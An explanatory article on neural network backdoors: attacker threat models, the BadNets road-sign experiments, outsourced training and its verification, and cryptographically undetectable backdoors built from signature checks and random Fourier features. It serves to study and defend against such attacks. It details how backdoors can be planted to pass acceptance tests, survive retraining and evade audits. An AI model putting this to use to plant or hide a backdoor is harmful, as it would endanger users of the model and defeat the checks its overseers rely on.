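# Threat models and attacker capabilities for neural network backdoors

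## What a neural network backdoor is and how its attacker is described

A neural network backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that stays hidden until a condition the attacker chose occurs. The trigger is the input feature or condition that activates the backdoor, and the payload is the resulting behaviour. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built an example that later surveys still repeat. Their road-sign classifier does well on ordinary signs but reads a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when a small sticker is on it. The sticker is the trigger and the misreading is the payload. A car that relied on this classifier could drive through a junction without stopping.

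The classifier does well on photographs without a sticker, so ordinary testing gives its owner no reason to suspect a backdoor. Researchers describe who could have planted it in a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, control, knowledge and limits, and what the victim can check.

### How developers train a model, and who can interfere

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. The sign classifier takes the pixel values of a photograph and outputs a probability for each class of sign, and the class with the highest probability is its answer. The developer chooses the architecture, which is the number, size and arrangement of the layers of computation, and training then finds the weights.

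To train the classifier, the developer collects photographs of road signs, and people label each one with the right class. A training program runs the photographs through the network and computes a loss, a number that grows as the network's answers move away from the labels. The program adjusts the weights slightly so that the loss falls, and repeats this many times. For n photographs x₁ to xₙ with labels y₁ to yₙ, it tries to make this sum small:

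L(F(x₁), y₁) + L(F(x₂), y₂) + … + L(F(xₙ), yₙ)

Here F is the network and L is the loss on a single photograph. The developer saves the resulting weights in a file, called a checkpoint, and measures the network's accuracy on photographs kept out of training. Other people may download the checkpoint and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own data, for instance to recognise another country's signs. Then someone deploys the model in a car.

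Nearly all of these steps give an attacker an opening. An outsider can post doctored photographs where the developer is likely to collect them. The maintainer of a software library, or an intruder who gets into it, can change what the training program does. Developers without enough computing power often hire a cloud company to train the model, and that company controls the whole run and returns the weights. Whoever publishes a checkpoint can alter the weights before anyone downloads them. An employee may have access to several steps. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, reviewed the attacks known at the time and found openings at every stage except testing, where the attacker wants the backdoor to stay inactive. After deployment, for example, a hostile program on the same server can flip individual bits of the weights in memory.

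The sum above also shows why doctored photographs can be enough to create a backdoor. Suppose an attacker adds pictures of stop signs with the sticker, all labelled as speed-limit signs. Each picture adds one term to the sum, and the training program handles it like any other term. Training can lower those terms by tying the sticker to the speed-limit class, with little effect on the terms for ordinary signs, which don't have the sticker. Gu and colleagues point out that recognising some property of an input and treating such inputs specially is a normal use of a neural network. For that reason, they expect backdoors to remain a threat even if others make progress against different attacks.

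Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, go through much the same steps on a larger scale. The developer gathers text from across the internet and trains the network to predict the next piece of text, so nobody has to label the data. Smaller rounds of training follow, first on answers that people wrote or selected and then on people's comparisons between answers. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) observe in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a reference document from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that different organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build applications on it. Each handover adds a party who could interfere, and the last party may see very little of what happened at the start.

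### The formal definition and the measurements

Let F be the backdoored network and T the operation that applies the trigger, so that T(x) is the photograph x with a sticker on the sign. Two conditions define the backdoor:

- F(x) = y for an ordinary input x whose correct label is y.
- F(T(x)) = t, where t is the output that the attacker wants.

Both conditions hold for most inputs but not all, since even honestly trained networks make mistakes. Gu and colleagues therefore define the first condition by the accuracy the user requires before accepting the model. For the second, they require the answer to differ from the one an honestly trained network would give.

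*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists several forms the operation T can take, including visible patches, faint patterns spread over the whole image, geometric warps and natural attributes such as a pair of glasses. In a language model, it can be a word or a phrase. Triggers also vary in scope. A backdoor is class-specific if the sticker changes the reading of stop signs only, and class-agnostic if it turns every kind of sign into a speed-limit sign. Gao and colleagues note that most published attacks and defences are class-agnostic.

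Experimenters report three numbers. The poisoning rate, m/n, is the number of poisoned samples divided by the number of samples in the training set. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model gets right. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model produces the payload.

In an invented example, a developer trains a model on 10,000 photographs, including 100 from an attacker that have stickers and false labels. The poisoning rate is 100/10,000, or 1%. The model classifies 1,860 of 2,000 new photographs without stickers correctly, a clean accuracy of 93%. A model trained on clean data would have classified 1,870 correctly, or 93.5%, and the difference is too small to cause alarm. The attacker then tests the sticker on 400 new stop signs, and the model classifies 380 of them as speed-limit signs, an attack success rate of 95%. Even if two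 of the developer's 2,000 test photographs showed a stickered stop sign, they could change the clean accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

Comparing such numbers across studies takes care. Abbasi and colleagues divide by the size of the dataset before the attacker inserts anything, so their 10% poisoning rate means about 9.1% of the enlarged training set. Their formula for attack success also averages over the whole test set, which, with a class-agnostic trigger, includes speed-limit signs that the model would have classified correctly anyway. If a third of the test images belong to the target class, a perfectly accurate model with no backdoor would score about 33%, provided the sticker doesn't change its predictions.

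The attacker's planted trigger may also not be the only one that works. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) used defences to reduce the planted trigger's success rate in backdoored image classifiers to the level of guessing. They then searched for other small changes to the images that shift the network's internal activations in the same direction as the planted trigger had. These alternative triggers succeeded more than 90% of the time, so a low success rate for the planted trigger does not show that the backdoor is gone. However, the search also aims directly at the target label, and searches of that kind can cause misclassifications in networks that have no backdoor. The case that the alternative triggers use the backdoor therefore depends on how closely they line up with the original direction.

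### Adversarial examples and malware

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. The attacker doesn't have to tamper with anything before deployment, and Gu and colleagues call such inputs "bugs in non-malicious models". The attacker has to work out the alteration from the model itself, either by reading its weights or by sending it many queries, and usually has to repeat this for each input. With a backdoor, the attacker chooses the trigger freely in advance and can reuse it. Gao and colleagues add that backdoor triggers are less affected by changes in lighting and viewpoint, which makes them more practical in physical settings.

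The adversarial example most like a backdoor is the universal adversarial patch, a single computed pattern that causes errors on many different inputs to a model nobody has tampered with. Gao and colleagues describe it as a kind of "ghost" backdoor because the effect looks the same although nobody planted it. They note that the patch's appearance depends on the model, whereas a trigger can look like anything, and that the patch usually succeeds less often. Finding a pattern that causes such errors in a finished model therefore doesn't show that anyone tampered with it.

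Malware in a model file is different from a backdoor, though it reaches victims by the same route as a malicious checkpoint. Some file formats for sharing models can hold program instructions as well as weights. The best known is pickle, Python's built-in format, and loading a pickle file can run whatever instructions it contains. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, describe these attacks as targeting "the host system itself rather than the functionality of the model". *DITTO* (2026), which presents a scanner for pickle files, uses a similar threat model. The attacker has no earlier access to the victim's machine, publishes a file on a public model hub, and wants the file to run commands on the machine or send data out of it when loaded.

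Unlike malware embedded in a model file, a backdoor needs no malicious code. It can sit entirely in the weights, which are ordinary numbers, and it does nothing to the computer that loads them. MITRE, a US research organisation that catalogues attacks on AI systems, also distinguishes the two. Its *Manipulate AI Model* lists changing the weights, changing the architecture and embedding malware as separate ways an attacker can manipulate a model. MITRE's *Embed Malware* adds that a model with malicious code in its file may still operate as expected.

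A loader that accepts only numerical weights blocks a good deal of malware, but it does not stop a backdoor in the weights. The following two findings about dangerous models concern what happens when someone loads a file, and neither gives an estimate of how many shared models have backdoors in their weights. Digregorio and colleagues cite a report from Hugging Face, a large public hub for sharing models, that by April 2025 the security company Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions and flagged 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. *PickleBall* (2025) reports that almost all malicious models on the hub use the pickle format.

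### Five questions about an attacker

Two attackers can plant the same sticker backdoor from very different positions. Five questions bring out the difference.

1. What does the attacker control? It may be a handful of training samples, the labels, the training program, the whole training run or the finished weights.
2. What does the attacker know about the data, the architecture and the training procedure?
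3. What can the attacker not touch? A cloud company that trains the sign classifier has to return the architecture that the customer ordered, and it doesn't see the photographs on which the customer will test the result.
4. Must the attacker alter inputs after deployment? In the running example someone has to go and put a sticker on a stop sign.
5. What can the victim inspect? It could be the data, the code, the weights, or only the model's answers.

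The standard terms for an attacker's knowledge are white-box, black-box and grey-box. Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker, in their definition, knows little or nothing about the system and can at most send the model inputs and read its outputs. A grey-box attacker is between the two and may, for example, know the architecture but not the weights, or have data resembling the training data. White-box assumptions are often unrealistic, and researchers make them mainly to test a system against the worst case.

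These terms fit backdoors a little awkwardly because the attacker often acts before the model exists. Someone who posts doctored photographs for a developer to collect can't yet know the model's weights. At most, they can guess the architecture and train a substitute to practise on. Knowledge is also separate from control. An engineer may have read-only access to a dataset, while a stranger who contributes a few images to it may know nothing about the rest.

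Vassilev and colleagues state that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both the training data and the inputs after deployment. That description fits the sticker but is too strict for triggers that occur naturally. Gao and colleagues show facial features such as arched eyebrows as triggers, and a backdoor of that kind can activate without anyone altering the input. It is also harder to keep secret, since a trigger that appears often in normal use is likely to reveal the backdoor.

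Victims' access varies just as much. Abbasi and colleagues apply the same terms to defenders. A white-box defender has the model's internals, the training data, or both, while a black-box defender can only send queries. They also separate defenders who can inspect the training data from those who have only the model. A developer who trains in-house can in principle inspect everything, though there may be too much data to read. Someone who downloads a checkpoint has the weights but may never see the training data, and a customer of an online service sees only the model's answers.

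The table lists the five settings from research on these attackers that are most relevant to who can plant a backdoor. It leaves out attacks on memory after deployment and attacks on federated learning, in which many participants jointly train one model.

| Setting | The attacker | What the attacker can change |
|---|---|---|
| Outsourced training | The company that runs the training | The whole training run and the weights it returns |
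| Supplied checkpoint | The publisher of a pretrained model | The weights, before the victim downloads and adapts them |
| Compromised training code | Someone who alters the training software | The training program, without access to the victim's data |
| Poisoned dataset | An outsider whose samples end up in the training data | Some training samples, and sometimes their labels |
| Insider at an AI laboratory | An employee or contractor | Data, code, training runs or weights, depending on the job |

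## Outsourced training: the BadNets experiments

In 2017, training a good image classifier could take weeks on many processors, so many people outsourced the work to a cloud company. Gu and colleagues worked out what a dishonest company could do.

### The acceptance test

Their model has two parties, a user and a trainer. The user sends the trainer an architecture and the training data, and the trainer sends back the weights. The user doesn't fully trust the trainer, so they keep some labelled examples private and accept the network F only if

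A(F, D) ≥ a*

Here D is the private validation set, A is the network's accuracy on it, and a* is the lowest accuracy the user will accept. The user might base a* on experience with the task, the accuracy of a simpler model trained in-house, or a contract with the trainer.

A dishonest trainer has to pass this test with a backdoored network. In a targeted attack, the trainer chooses which wrong answer the network gives, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign, while an untargeted attack can produce any wrong answer.

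The test can't reveal the backdoor because the images in D don't contain the trigger. Raising the accuracy threshold a* doesn't help, since a backdoored network can be as accurate as a clean one and so pass any threshold that the clean one passes. The user would have to test with the trigger, which only the trainer knows. More sophisticated tests may also fail, since cryptographers have designed backdoors that no efficient test can find.

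Gu and colleagues let the trainer change the training procedure in any way. The trainer can add samples with false labels, change settings such as the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights), or set the weights by hand. The only limits are that the trainer cannot see the user's validation set or change the architecture the user specified.

Because the architecture is fixed, the trainer cannot add a second network to detect the trigger and a final layer to switch to the wrong answer when it appears. The user would notice the extra parts. The trainer therefore has to find weights that make the network the user ordered both classify inputs and respond to the trigger. The experiments tested whether such weights exist.

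### Handwritten digits and US road signs

The first experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. An honestly trained network classified 99.5% of the test images correctly. The trigger was either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner. Gu and colleagues checked that this corner is always dark in the original images, so the trigger couldn't appear by accident. They copied randomly chosen training images, added the trigger and a false label to the copies, and trained a network on the enlarged set.

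BadNets used the single-pixel trigger to test all 90 ways of making one digit read as another. Each attack succeeded on at least 99.91% of triggered images and raised the error rate on ordinary images by at most 0.17 percentage points. In another version, the trigger made the network read every digit as the next one up. This succeeded on more than 99% of triggered images, and the network's error rate on ordinary images was slightly lower than the clean network's (0.48% against 0.50%). The attack still worked when triggered images made up 10% of the training set, the smallest share tested.

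The second experiment used a larger network that finds road signs in photographs taken from a car and sorts them into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. Gu and colleagues trained it on a US dataset of 8,612 images. Each trigger was a picture about the size of a Post-it note, placed at the bottom of the sign, and the payload was to classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
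|---|---|---|
| Honestly trained | 90.0% | not applicable |
| Yellow square trigger | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Bomb trigger | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Flower trigger | 90.2% | 93.7% |

Some of these backdoors were better hidden than others. The flower network would have passed any average-accuracy test that the honest network passed, but a user who had set a* at 88% would have rejected the network with the bomb trigger. That network also classified only 76.3% of ordinary speed-limit signs correctly, against 88.3% for the honest one, so checking each class separately would have made the problem more obvious. However, the trainer can hold back some of the user's training data, test several candidates on it and return the best.

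In an untargeted version with the yellow square, the network correctly classified only 1.3% of signs with the trigger. The square itself caused little of this drop, since the network trained without a backdoor still classified 82.0% of the same images correctly. The untargeted backdoor also lowered accuracy on ordinary signs more than the targeted version did, to 86.4%.

Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This single photograph shows that a physical trigger can work, but not how often it works at different distances, from different angles or in different weather.

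### Retraining on Swedish signs

In the other scenario, the user downloads a trained network from an online repository and adapts it to a new task, which is called transfer learning. This is harder for the attacker because the user does the last part of the training on clean data. Gu and colleagues tested this scenario by adapting a backdoored US sign network to recognise Swedish signs. They kept its convolutional layers, which pick out visual features, and retrained the final layers from scratch on Swedish photographs without any trigger.

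A Swedish network built from the honest US network got 72.7% of ordinary signs right and 70.2% of signs with the trigger. The one built from the backdoored US network got 74.9% and 61.6% right, respectively. On ordinary signs, the victim would have seen slightly higher accuracy than with the honest network, but the trigger lowered accuracy by 13.3 points.

The backdoor survived because the user kept the layer that contained it, the last convolutional layer of the US network. Three groups of units in that layer responded only when the trigger was present, and the same units responded to triggered Swedish signs. But the attacker lost some control, as the measured effect was a general loss of accuracy rather than a misreading the attacker had chosen.

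To strengthen the effect, Gu and colleagues multiplied the weights leading into those units by a factor k before passing on the US network. This is a simple case of editing weights without further training. With k = 20, the Swedish network's accuracy on triggered signs fell to 45.1%, which is 25 points below the honest network on the same images. This gap appears to be the source of the 25% average drop reported in the paper's abstract. Without the strengthening, the gap was only 8.6 points.

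The stronger effect also reduced accuracy on clean inputs. At k = 20 it was 68.3%, 4.4 points below the backdoor-free Swedish network, and at k = 100 it was 59.4%. A user who knew roughly what accuracy to expect could have become suspicious.

This attack works only if a victim downloads the backdoored model. In the expanded 2019 version of the paper, Gu and colleagues examined two popular sources of pretrained models. The first was the Caffe Model Zoo, a public list of models for the Caffe software. Each model's page was supposed to give a hash, a short code computed from the file, so that users could check that nobody had altered it, but 20 of 27 pages had none. One popular model had a hash that didn't match its file, and none of the 25 comments on its page mentioned the mismatch.

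The second source was Keras, a widely used programming library that downloads models automatically. Because of a bug, its download function didn't check the hash. When Gu and colleagues replaced the correct hash with zeros, Keras still loaded the model. They reported the bug to the Keras developers.

These weaknesses would have let an attacker replace a clean model file with a backdoored one, either on the server or in transit over an unencrypted connection. Working hash checks would prevent some of these replacements, but they wouldn't stop someone from publishing a backdoored model with a correct hash.

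### Full control, used mostly for data poisoning

The BadNets trainer may do almost anything, but Gu and colleagues "primarily use" training-set poisoning, in which the trainer only adds triggered images with false labels. They note that earlier poisoning research usually gave the attacker a fixed share of the data and no control over the training algorithm. They dropped those limits because deep learning is expensive and people often outsource it.

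The experiments only partly support the way later work often cites BadNets, as the standard data-poisoning attack in which the attacker controls some samples and nothing else. An outsider could in principle add the same kind of image, but in some of the digit attacks Gu and colleagues also had to change the learning rate and the batch size (the number of samples in each step) before training would converge, which an outsider can't do. Their trainer also had the user's whole training set and could poison a tenth of it or more. Strengthening the Swedish backdoor required access to the finished weights. The experiments therefore show what a training company can do, but leave open how much of it an outsider with a few samples could match.

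### Training services in 2025 and 2026

The business that BadNets describes is usually called machine learning as a service. As evidence of demand, Gu and colleagues mention that the hourly price of a large Amazon machine reached its maximum of $144 two days before a major conference deadline in 2017. Renting a machine isn't quite the same as outsourcing the training, because customers who rent run their own training program, and a dishonest provider has to interfere with it through the hardware or the system software.

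Other services take over the training itself. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, name Replicate, Together AI, Amazon SageMaker and OpenAI's fine-tuning service among the companies and products that train models for clients. The job is now often to adapt an existing model. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, describe organisations in fields such as healthcare and finance that take an open model and pay a provider to train it further on their own data. The provider controls the hardware, the low-level software and the data actually used in the run. If the customer gets the weights back, this setup is close to the BadNets threat model.

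To fine-tune a closed model, the customer sends training examples to the provider, which keeps the fine-tuned weights and answers queries. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) lists what can go wrong. A malicious employee could add backdoor samples to the training set and delete them after training. The provider could also serve a cheaper model than the one the customer paid for, or alter individual answers.

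This provider is stronger than the BadNets trainer because the customer can't inspect the architecture and has to send any private test questions through the provider's servers. A company that controls both the training and the answers doesn't need a backdoor to produce a false answer, but a backdoor could be useful to an employee who has access only to the training job.

People who use an existing model depend on its trainer in the same way as those who order a custom one. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a few laboratories train the foundation models on which many others build. Users can check simple properties of such a model, but it is much harder for them to confirm how it behaves on every input that matters to them.

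### Can the customer check the training?

The customer may not need to find the backdoor in the finished network if someone can check how the provider trained it. An auditor with the same data, program and starting weights could repeat the run and compare the results. But customers usually outsource training because the run is too expensive for them, and repeating it is expensive too. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, estimate that a government that routinely audited by repeating whole runs would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined.

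Repeating the training honestly can also produce different weights. Computers round numbers after each operation, so the order of a sum can change its result. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each sum rounds down to 100, but adding the two 0.4s first and then 100 gives 101. Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums among many parallel units, and different types of GPU split them differently. These small differences grow over a long training run. An auditor who expects identical weights will therefore accuse honest trainers, but allowing some difference lets a dishonest trainer hide changes within that margin. Srivastava and colleagues report that researchers have forged evidence for proof-of-learning, an early scheme that compares saved weights in this way.

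Srivastava and colleagues' own method removes the differences by having the trainer calculate with more digits than the finished model needs and round after each intermediate computation, so that two GPUs nearly always get the same number. When a value is close to the boundary between rounding up and rounding down, the trainer records which way it was rounded and the auditor rounds it the same way. They got identical results on three types of GPU for an image network with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million. Both the trainer and the auditor keep hashes of the weights at regular intervals. If the auditor gets a different result, a binary search through the hashes finds where the two runs first diverged, which the customer can use as evidence.

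The trainer's run takes 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual. The auditor still has to repeat the entire run, which takes 1.3 to 1.7 times as long as usual. The trainer must also show the auditor the weights, which the owner of a closed model may refuse to do.

Su and colleagues reduce the work by checking only parts of the run. The provider first commits to a record of checkpoints that it can't change later. A committee then picks intervals at random, repeats them, and compares the gradients. It rejects differences larger than those between honest runs on different hardware. The system adds 14.3% to the computation, not counting the initial measurement of how much honest runs differ. None of the tested attacks succeeded, including one by an attacker who knew the permitted range of differences. The same attack got past each of three older schemes in at least one setting.

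Random checks can miss tampering that is confined to a few intervals. If a provider tampers with 10 of 1,000 intervals and the committee repeats 100 at random, it will miss all ten about 35% of the time. Su and colleagues therefore make the provider pay a deposit, which it loses if caught, and assume that providers try to maximise their expected payoff. This assumption makes sense for a company that cuts corners to save money, but someone who wants to sabotage a rival or serve a government might accept the loss. The method also covers only tampering that shows up in the gradients, not attacks on the extra values that the training program stores between steps.

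Choi and colleagues tried a less compute-intensive approach, which they call proof of training data. Language models do temporarily better on text they have just seen in training, so an auditor can test whether each saved checkpoint does better on the data that the trainer claims to have used just before it. The tests take as little as 1.3% of the compute used for the original training. They are better at finding missing samples than extra ones, however, and a BadNets trainer adds samples. The auditor can't test for text they don't know about. Repeating the right part of the run would expose the additions, but a trainer who adds a modest amount in a few places could escape detection. Choi and colleagues state that their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors.

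Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, try to close this gap by recording every step. A program on the trainer's machine stores a fingerprint of the weights and of the data at each update and repeats some updates at random. The fingerprint is designed to change if even a few weights are secretly altered, so a change that leaves it intact must involve many weights, which makes a random repeat more likely to catch it. Training a language model with about 2 billion weights this way took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory.

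Srivastava and colleagues' fast version depends on a disguised piece of software that runs on the trainer's own computer. It assumes that the trainer can't copy, alter or imitate this software, which is a lot to assume about a cloud company. Scale is also an open problem, because their imagined customer is an education start-up with a model of 70 billion weights, 35 times as many as in this test.

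A trainer can remove the need for a trusted auditor by supplying a cryptographic proof that the declared computation produced the weights. The proof can keep the data and the model secret. In 2024, Srivastava and colleagues cited a system that needed 22 minutes to handle one training step on 16 images for a network of 10 million weights. Liu and Sharma cite a 2025 system that takes less than a second per step for a network of the same size, but they still consider such methods too slow for practical use. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes work on proofs of training as at the prototype stage.

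Research has also turned to fine-tuning. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes that the trainer commit in advance to the data and the course of training, because later tests can't reliably determine whether a particular record was in the training set. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) requires the provider to prove only that the new model differs from a trusted original within agreed limits, such as limits on the size of the change or the number of weights affected. This restricts what a dishonest provider can do, but a backdoor that fits within the limits would still pass.

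Trusted hardware is the remaining option. Some processors, including NVIDIA's H100, can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement of what ran there. Srivastava and colleagues note that this slows training and that customers lose all protection if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one GPU. Su and colleagues add that the protected area can leak information or remain exposed to the machine that hosts it, which belongs to the suspected attacker when training is outsourced.

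Even a perfect check covers only the training steps after the declared starting point. If a provider honestly fine-tunes an open model that already contains a backdoor, the auditor starts from the same weights and gets the same result. The training run passes the check, but the customer's model may still contain the backdoor. The Swedish experiment showed that a backdoor can survive retraining on clean data.

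## Outsourced training with a backdoor that no efficient test can find

The BadNets customer checked only accuracy. A more careful customer could study the weights, search for triggers or hire an auditor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that for some models no efficient test can find the backdoor, provided that certain long-studied mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

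In one example, a bank pays a company to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it find a slight change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, that makes the model approve the loan. It could then sell these changes to applicants. The change can depend on the application, unlike the BadNets trigger, which was one fixed sticker.

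### Undetectability as a guessing game

Earlier definitions of a backdoor were informal and, as *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) points out, gave no guarantee about detection. Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as a pair of programs. The first trains the model F and outputs a key. The second takes the key and an ordinary input x and returns a nearby input x′ that F puts in the opposite class.

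Whether F is detectable depends on a game. A referee tosses a coin and, depending on the result, either trains a model H honestly or runs the dishonest program to get F. A tester, who knows both programs but not the key, examines the model and guesses which one produced it. The tester's advantage is

|Pr(tester answers "backdoored" when given F) − Pr(tester answers "backdoored" when given H)|

A tester who answers "backdoored" for 52% of backdoored models and 50% of honest ones has an advantage of 0.02 and guesses right in 51% of games. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient tester has a negligible advantage. Both terms are defined using a security parameter n, which is roughly the length of the key. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, and an advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² and every other inverse power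 of n.

The tester can only query the model in the black-box game, but receives its complete description in the white-box game. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that white-box undetectability is the stronger guarantee because a tester with the weights can also run any query. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a much weaker form of undetectability, in which the tester sees only averages such as overall accuracy, as in the BadNets acceptance test.

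An undetectable backdoor can't noticeably reduce accuracy, since measuring accuracy is an efficient test. For the same reason, triggered inputs must almost never occur in ordinary data. The definition also compares F with the output of a specific honest training program, so a claim of undetectability means little unless one knows what that program is.

### A signature check inside the model

The black-box construction uses digital signatures, which normally prove who wrote a message. The signer produces signatures with a secret signing key and publishes a matching verification key that anyone can use to check them. In a secure scheme, nobody without the signing key can forge a signature on a new message, even after seeing valid signatures on many messages of their own choosing.

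The dishonest trainer starts with an honest model H and adds a signature check that runs alongside it. The combined model F treats every input as three parts: the main content w, one bit y that names a class, and a string s. It works as follows:

- If s is a valid signature of w and y together, F outputs the class that y names.
- Otherwise, F outputs whatever H would have output.

To trigger the backdoor, the trainer leaves w unchanged, sets y to the class they want, signs w and y together, and writes the signature into s.

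In a toy version of the loan model, suppose that an application, together with the decision "approve", corresponds to the code number 5, and that the last two digits of the requested amount hold the signature. The check inside the model cubes the signature, divides the result by 33 and compares the remainder with the code. If the applicant asks for $20,014, the signature is 14. Since 14³ = 2,744 = 83 × 33 + 5, the remainder is 5 and the model approves the loan. A request for $20,000 fails the check and gets the honest model's decision. The trainer found the signature by raising 5 to a secret exponent, 7, and taking the remainder after division by 33, which is 14.

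A tester who doesn't know the secret exponent has to guess the right ending for a query, and only one of the 33 possible signatures works for each code. Every other query gets the same answer that the honest model would give. Trying all 33 is easy, and anyone who notices that 33 is 3 × 11 can work out the exponent. This example is a small version of RSA, a widely used signature method that uses a number hundreds of digits long instead of 33 and scrambles the message before signing it. With full-size RSA, finding a query that exposes the backdoor is as hard as forging a signature.

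One successful application doesn't help the next applicant either. If the next applicant's code is 6, copying the ending 14 fails because their application needs 30. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability. They prove that someone who can request triggered versions of many inputs is no better at making a new one than someone who has only the model. The BadNets sticker lacks this property because anyone who sees it can put a copy on another sign.

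The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on them. Given that assumption, the construction works for any training procedure, but the input must have room for a signature of a few hundred bits. A signature of that size fits in the least significant bits of a small photograph but not in the last digits of a loan amount.

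Someone who reads the weights can find the signature check, so this backdoor isn't white-box undetectable. They then know that the model has a backdoor, but they still can't find an input that triggers it, so they can't demonstrate the payload.

The BadNets trainer couldn't have used this method, because the customer had fixed the architecture. The method is suited to cases where the provider keeps the model on its own servers or the customer accepts whatever architecture the trainer chooses. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a network only four layers deep can check one type of signature, so the addition could be small compared with a large model. They suspect that a trainer could disguise the addition but do not prove this.

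Fine-tuning may not remove the check either. On inputs without a valid signature, the check always gives the same result, so in most versions training does not adjust its weights. Goldwasser and colleagues extend this idea to whole networks built from on/off units by running three copies of the network and taking a majority vote. Changing any single weight affects at most one copy and never the vote, so gradient descent, the usual training method, leaves every weight unchanged. A customer who tried to fine-tune such a network would notice that it did not change.

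### Tampering only with the random numbers

In the white-box construction, the trainer tampers only with the random numbers and leaves the data, the architecture and the training algorithm as the customer specified them.

It applies to random Fourier features, a method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht published in 2007. The network has one hidden layer, whose weights come from a random number generator and never change. Training adjusts only the final layer. For an input x, the network computes

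w₁cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + wₘcos(2π(gₘ·x + bₘ))

and chooses the class according to whether the sum is positive or negative. Each gᵢ is a list of random weights from the normal distribution (the bell curve), each bᵢ is a random shift between 0 and 1, and the wᵢ are the trained weights. The product g·x means multiplying the matching entries of g and x and adding up the results.

A dishonest trainer picks a secret key k, which is a list of numbers, and draws each gᵢ from a slightly different distribution, chosen so that gᵢ·k is always very close to a half-integer such as 0.5, 1.5 or 2.5. To trigger the backdoor, they add k to the input. This moves every cosine by an odd number of half-turns, which reverses its sign. For example, if g·x + b is 0.1, the cosine is about 0.81. If g·k is 1.5, the triggered input gives 1.6, and the cosine becomes −0.81. Because every term changes sign, the sum does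 too, and the network chooses the opposite class.

The backdoor works whatever the trained weights wᵢ are, because the reversal happens before the final layer. It works even if the final layer was trained to resist adversarial examples. The proof requires inputs to lie at least a small distance from the boundary between the classes, because the products are only approximately half-integers. The key can be sparse, so that the trigger changes few input values. In one version, the trigger changes at most a thousand values in an input of a million.

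The altered weights gᵢ follow an ordinary bell curve when projected onto almost any direction. When projected onto k, they fall into thin, evenly spaced layers, which is why cryptographers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". A tester who knew k would see the layers, but in hundreds of dimensions there are far too many directions to try.

The method's security depends on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Given a description of such a grid, the task is to find points, other than the origin, that are about as close to the origin as possible. This is easy in two dimensions but appears extremely hard in hundreds. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that no efficient algorithm can do it, even on a quantum computer. Nobody has proved this, but much of the cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers relies on the same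 kind of assumption.

The proof starts by supposing that someone has an efficient test for the backdoor. Given random-looking weights, they could use them as the hidden layer, train the final layer honestly and apply the test to the finished network. The result would show whether the weights came from the normal or the pancake distribution, and earlier work shows that an efficient way to tell the two apart would also solve the lattice problems. The argument still holds if the tester sees the training data and the random numbers.

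This creates a problem for the checks on training described in the previous section, because an auditor who repeats the run with the trainer's random numbers gets the same weights and finds nothing wrong. The customer therefore also has to control where the random numbers come from. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply them, that the trainer prove they came from an honest source, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them together. These measures help little if the customer has also hired the trainer for its expertise and so has no fixed training procedure to check.

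The random-feature backdoor is easy to copy. Anyone who has an input both with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other to get k, and then use k on any other input. The backdoor is still undetectable, but it may give the trainer less power than it first appears to. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* credits Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with the observation that someone without the key can efficiently produce stronger adversarial examples against this network than the key provides.

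A related construction replaces the cosines with ReLU units, which output zero for negative values and leave positive values unchanged. The trainer draws hidden-layer weights that vary slightly more along one secret direction, and adding that direction to an input raises the network's output above its threshold. The trigger can only change the output from the negative class to the positive one. Hiding the backdoor depends on another unproved assumption, that no efficient algorithm can find a small group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random graph.

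### Which models the 2022 proofs cover

| Construction | Models covered | What the tester may see | Assumption | Can an observer reuse the trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Any classifier, with an added component | Answers to queries | One-way functions exist | No |
| Random Fourier features | One hidden layer of random cosine units | Weights, data and random numbers | Lattice problems are hard | Yes |
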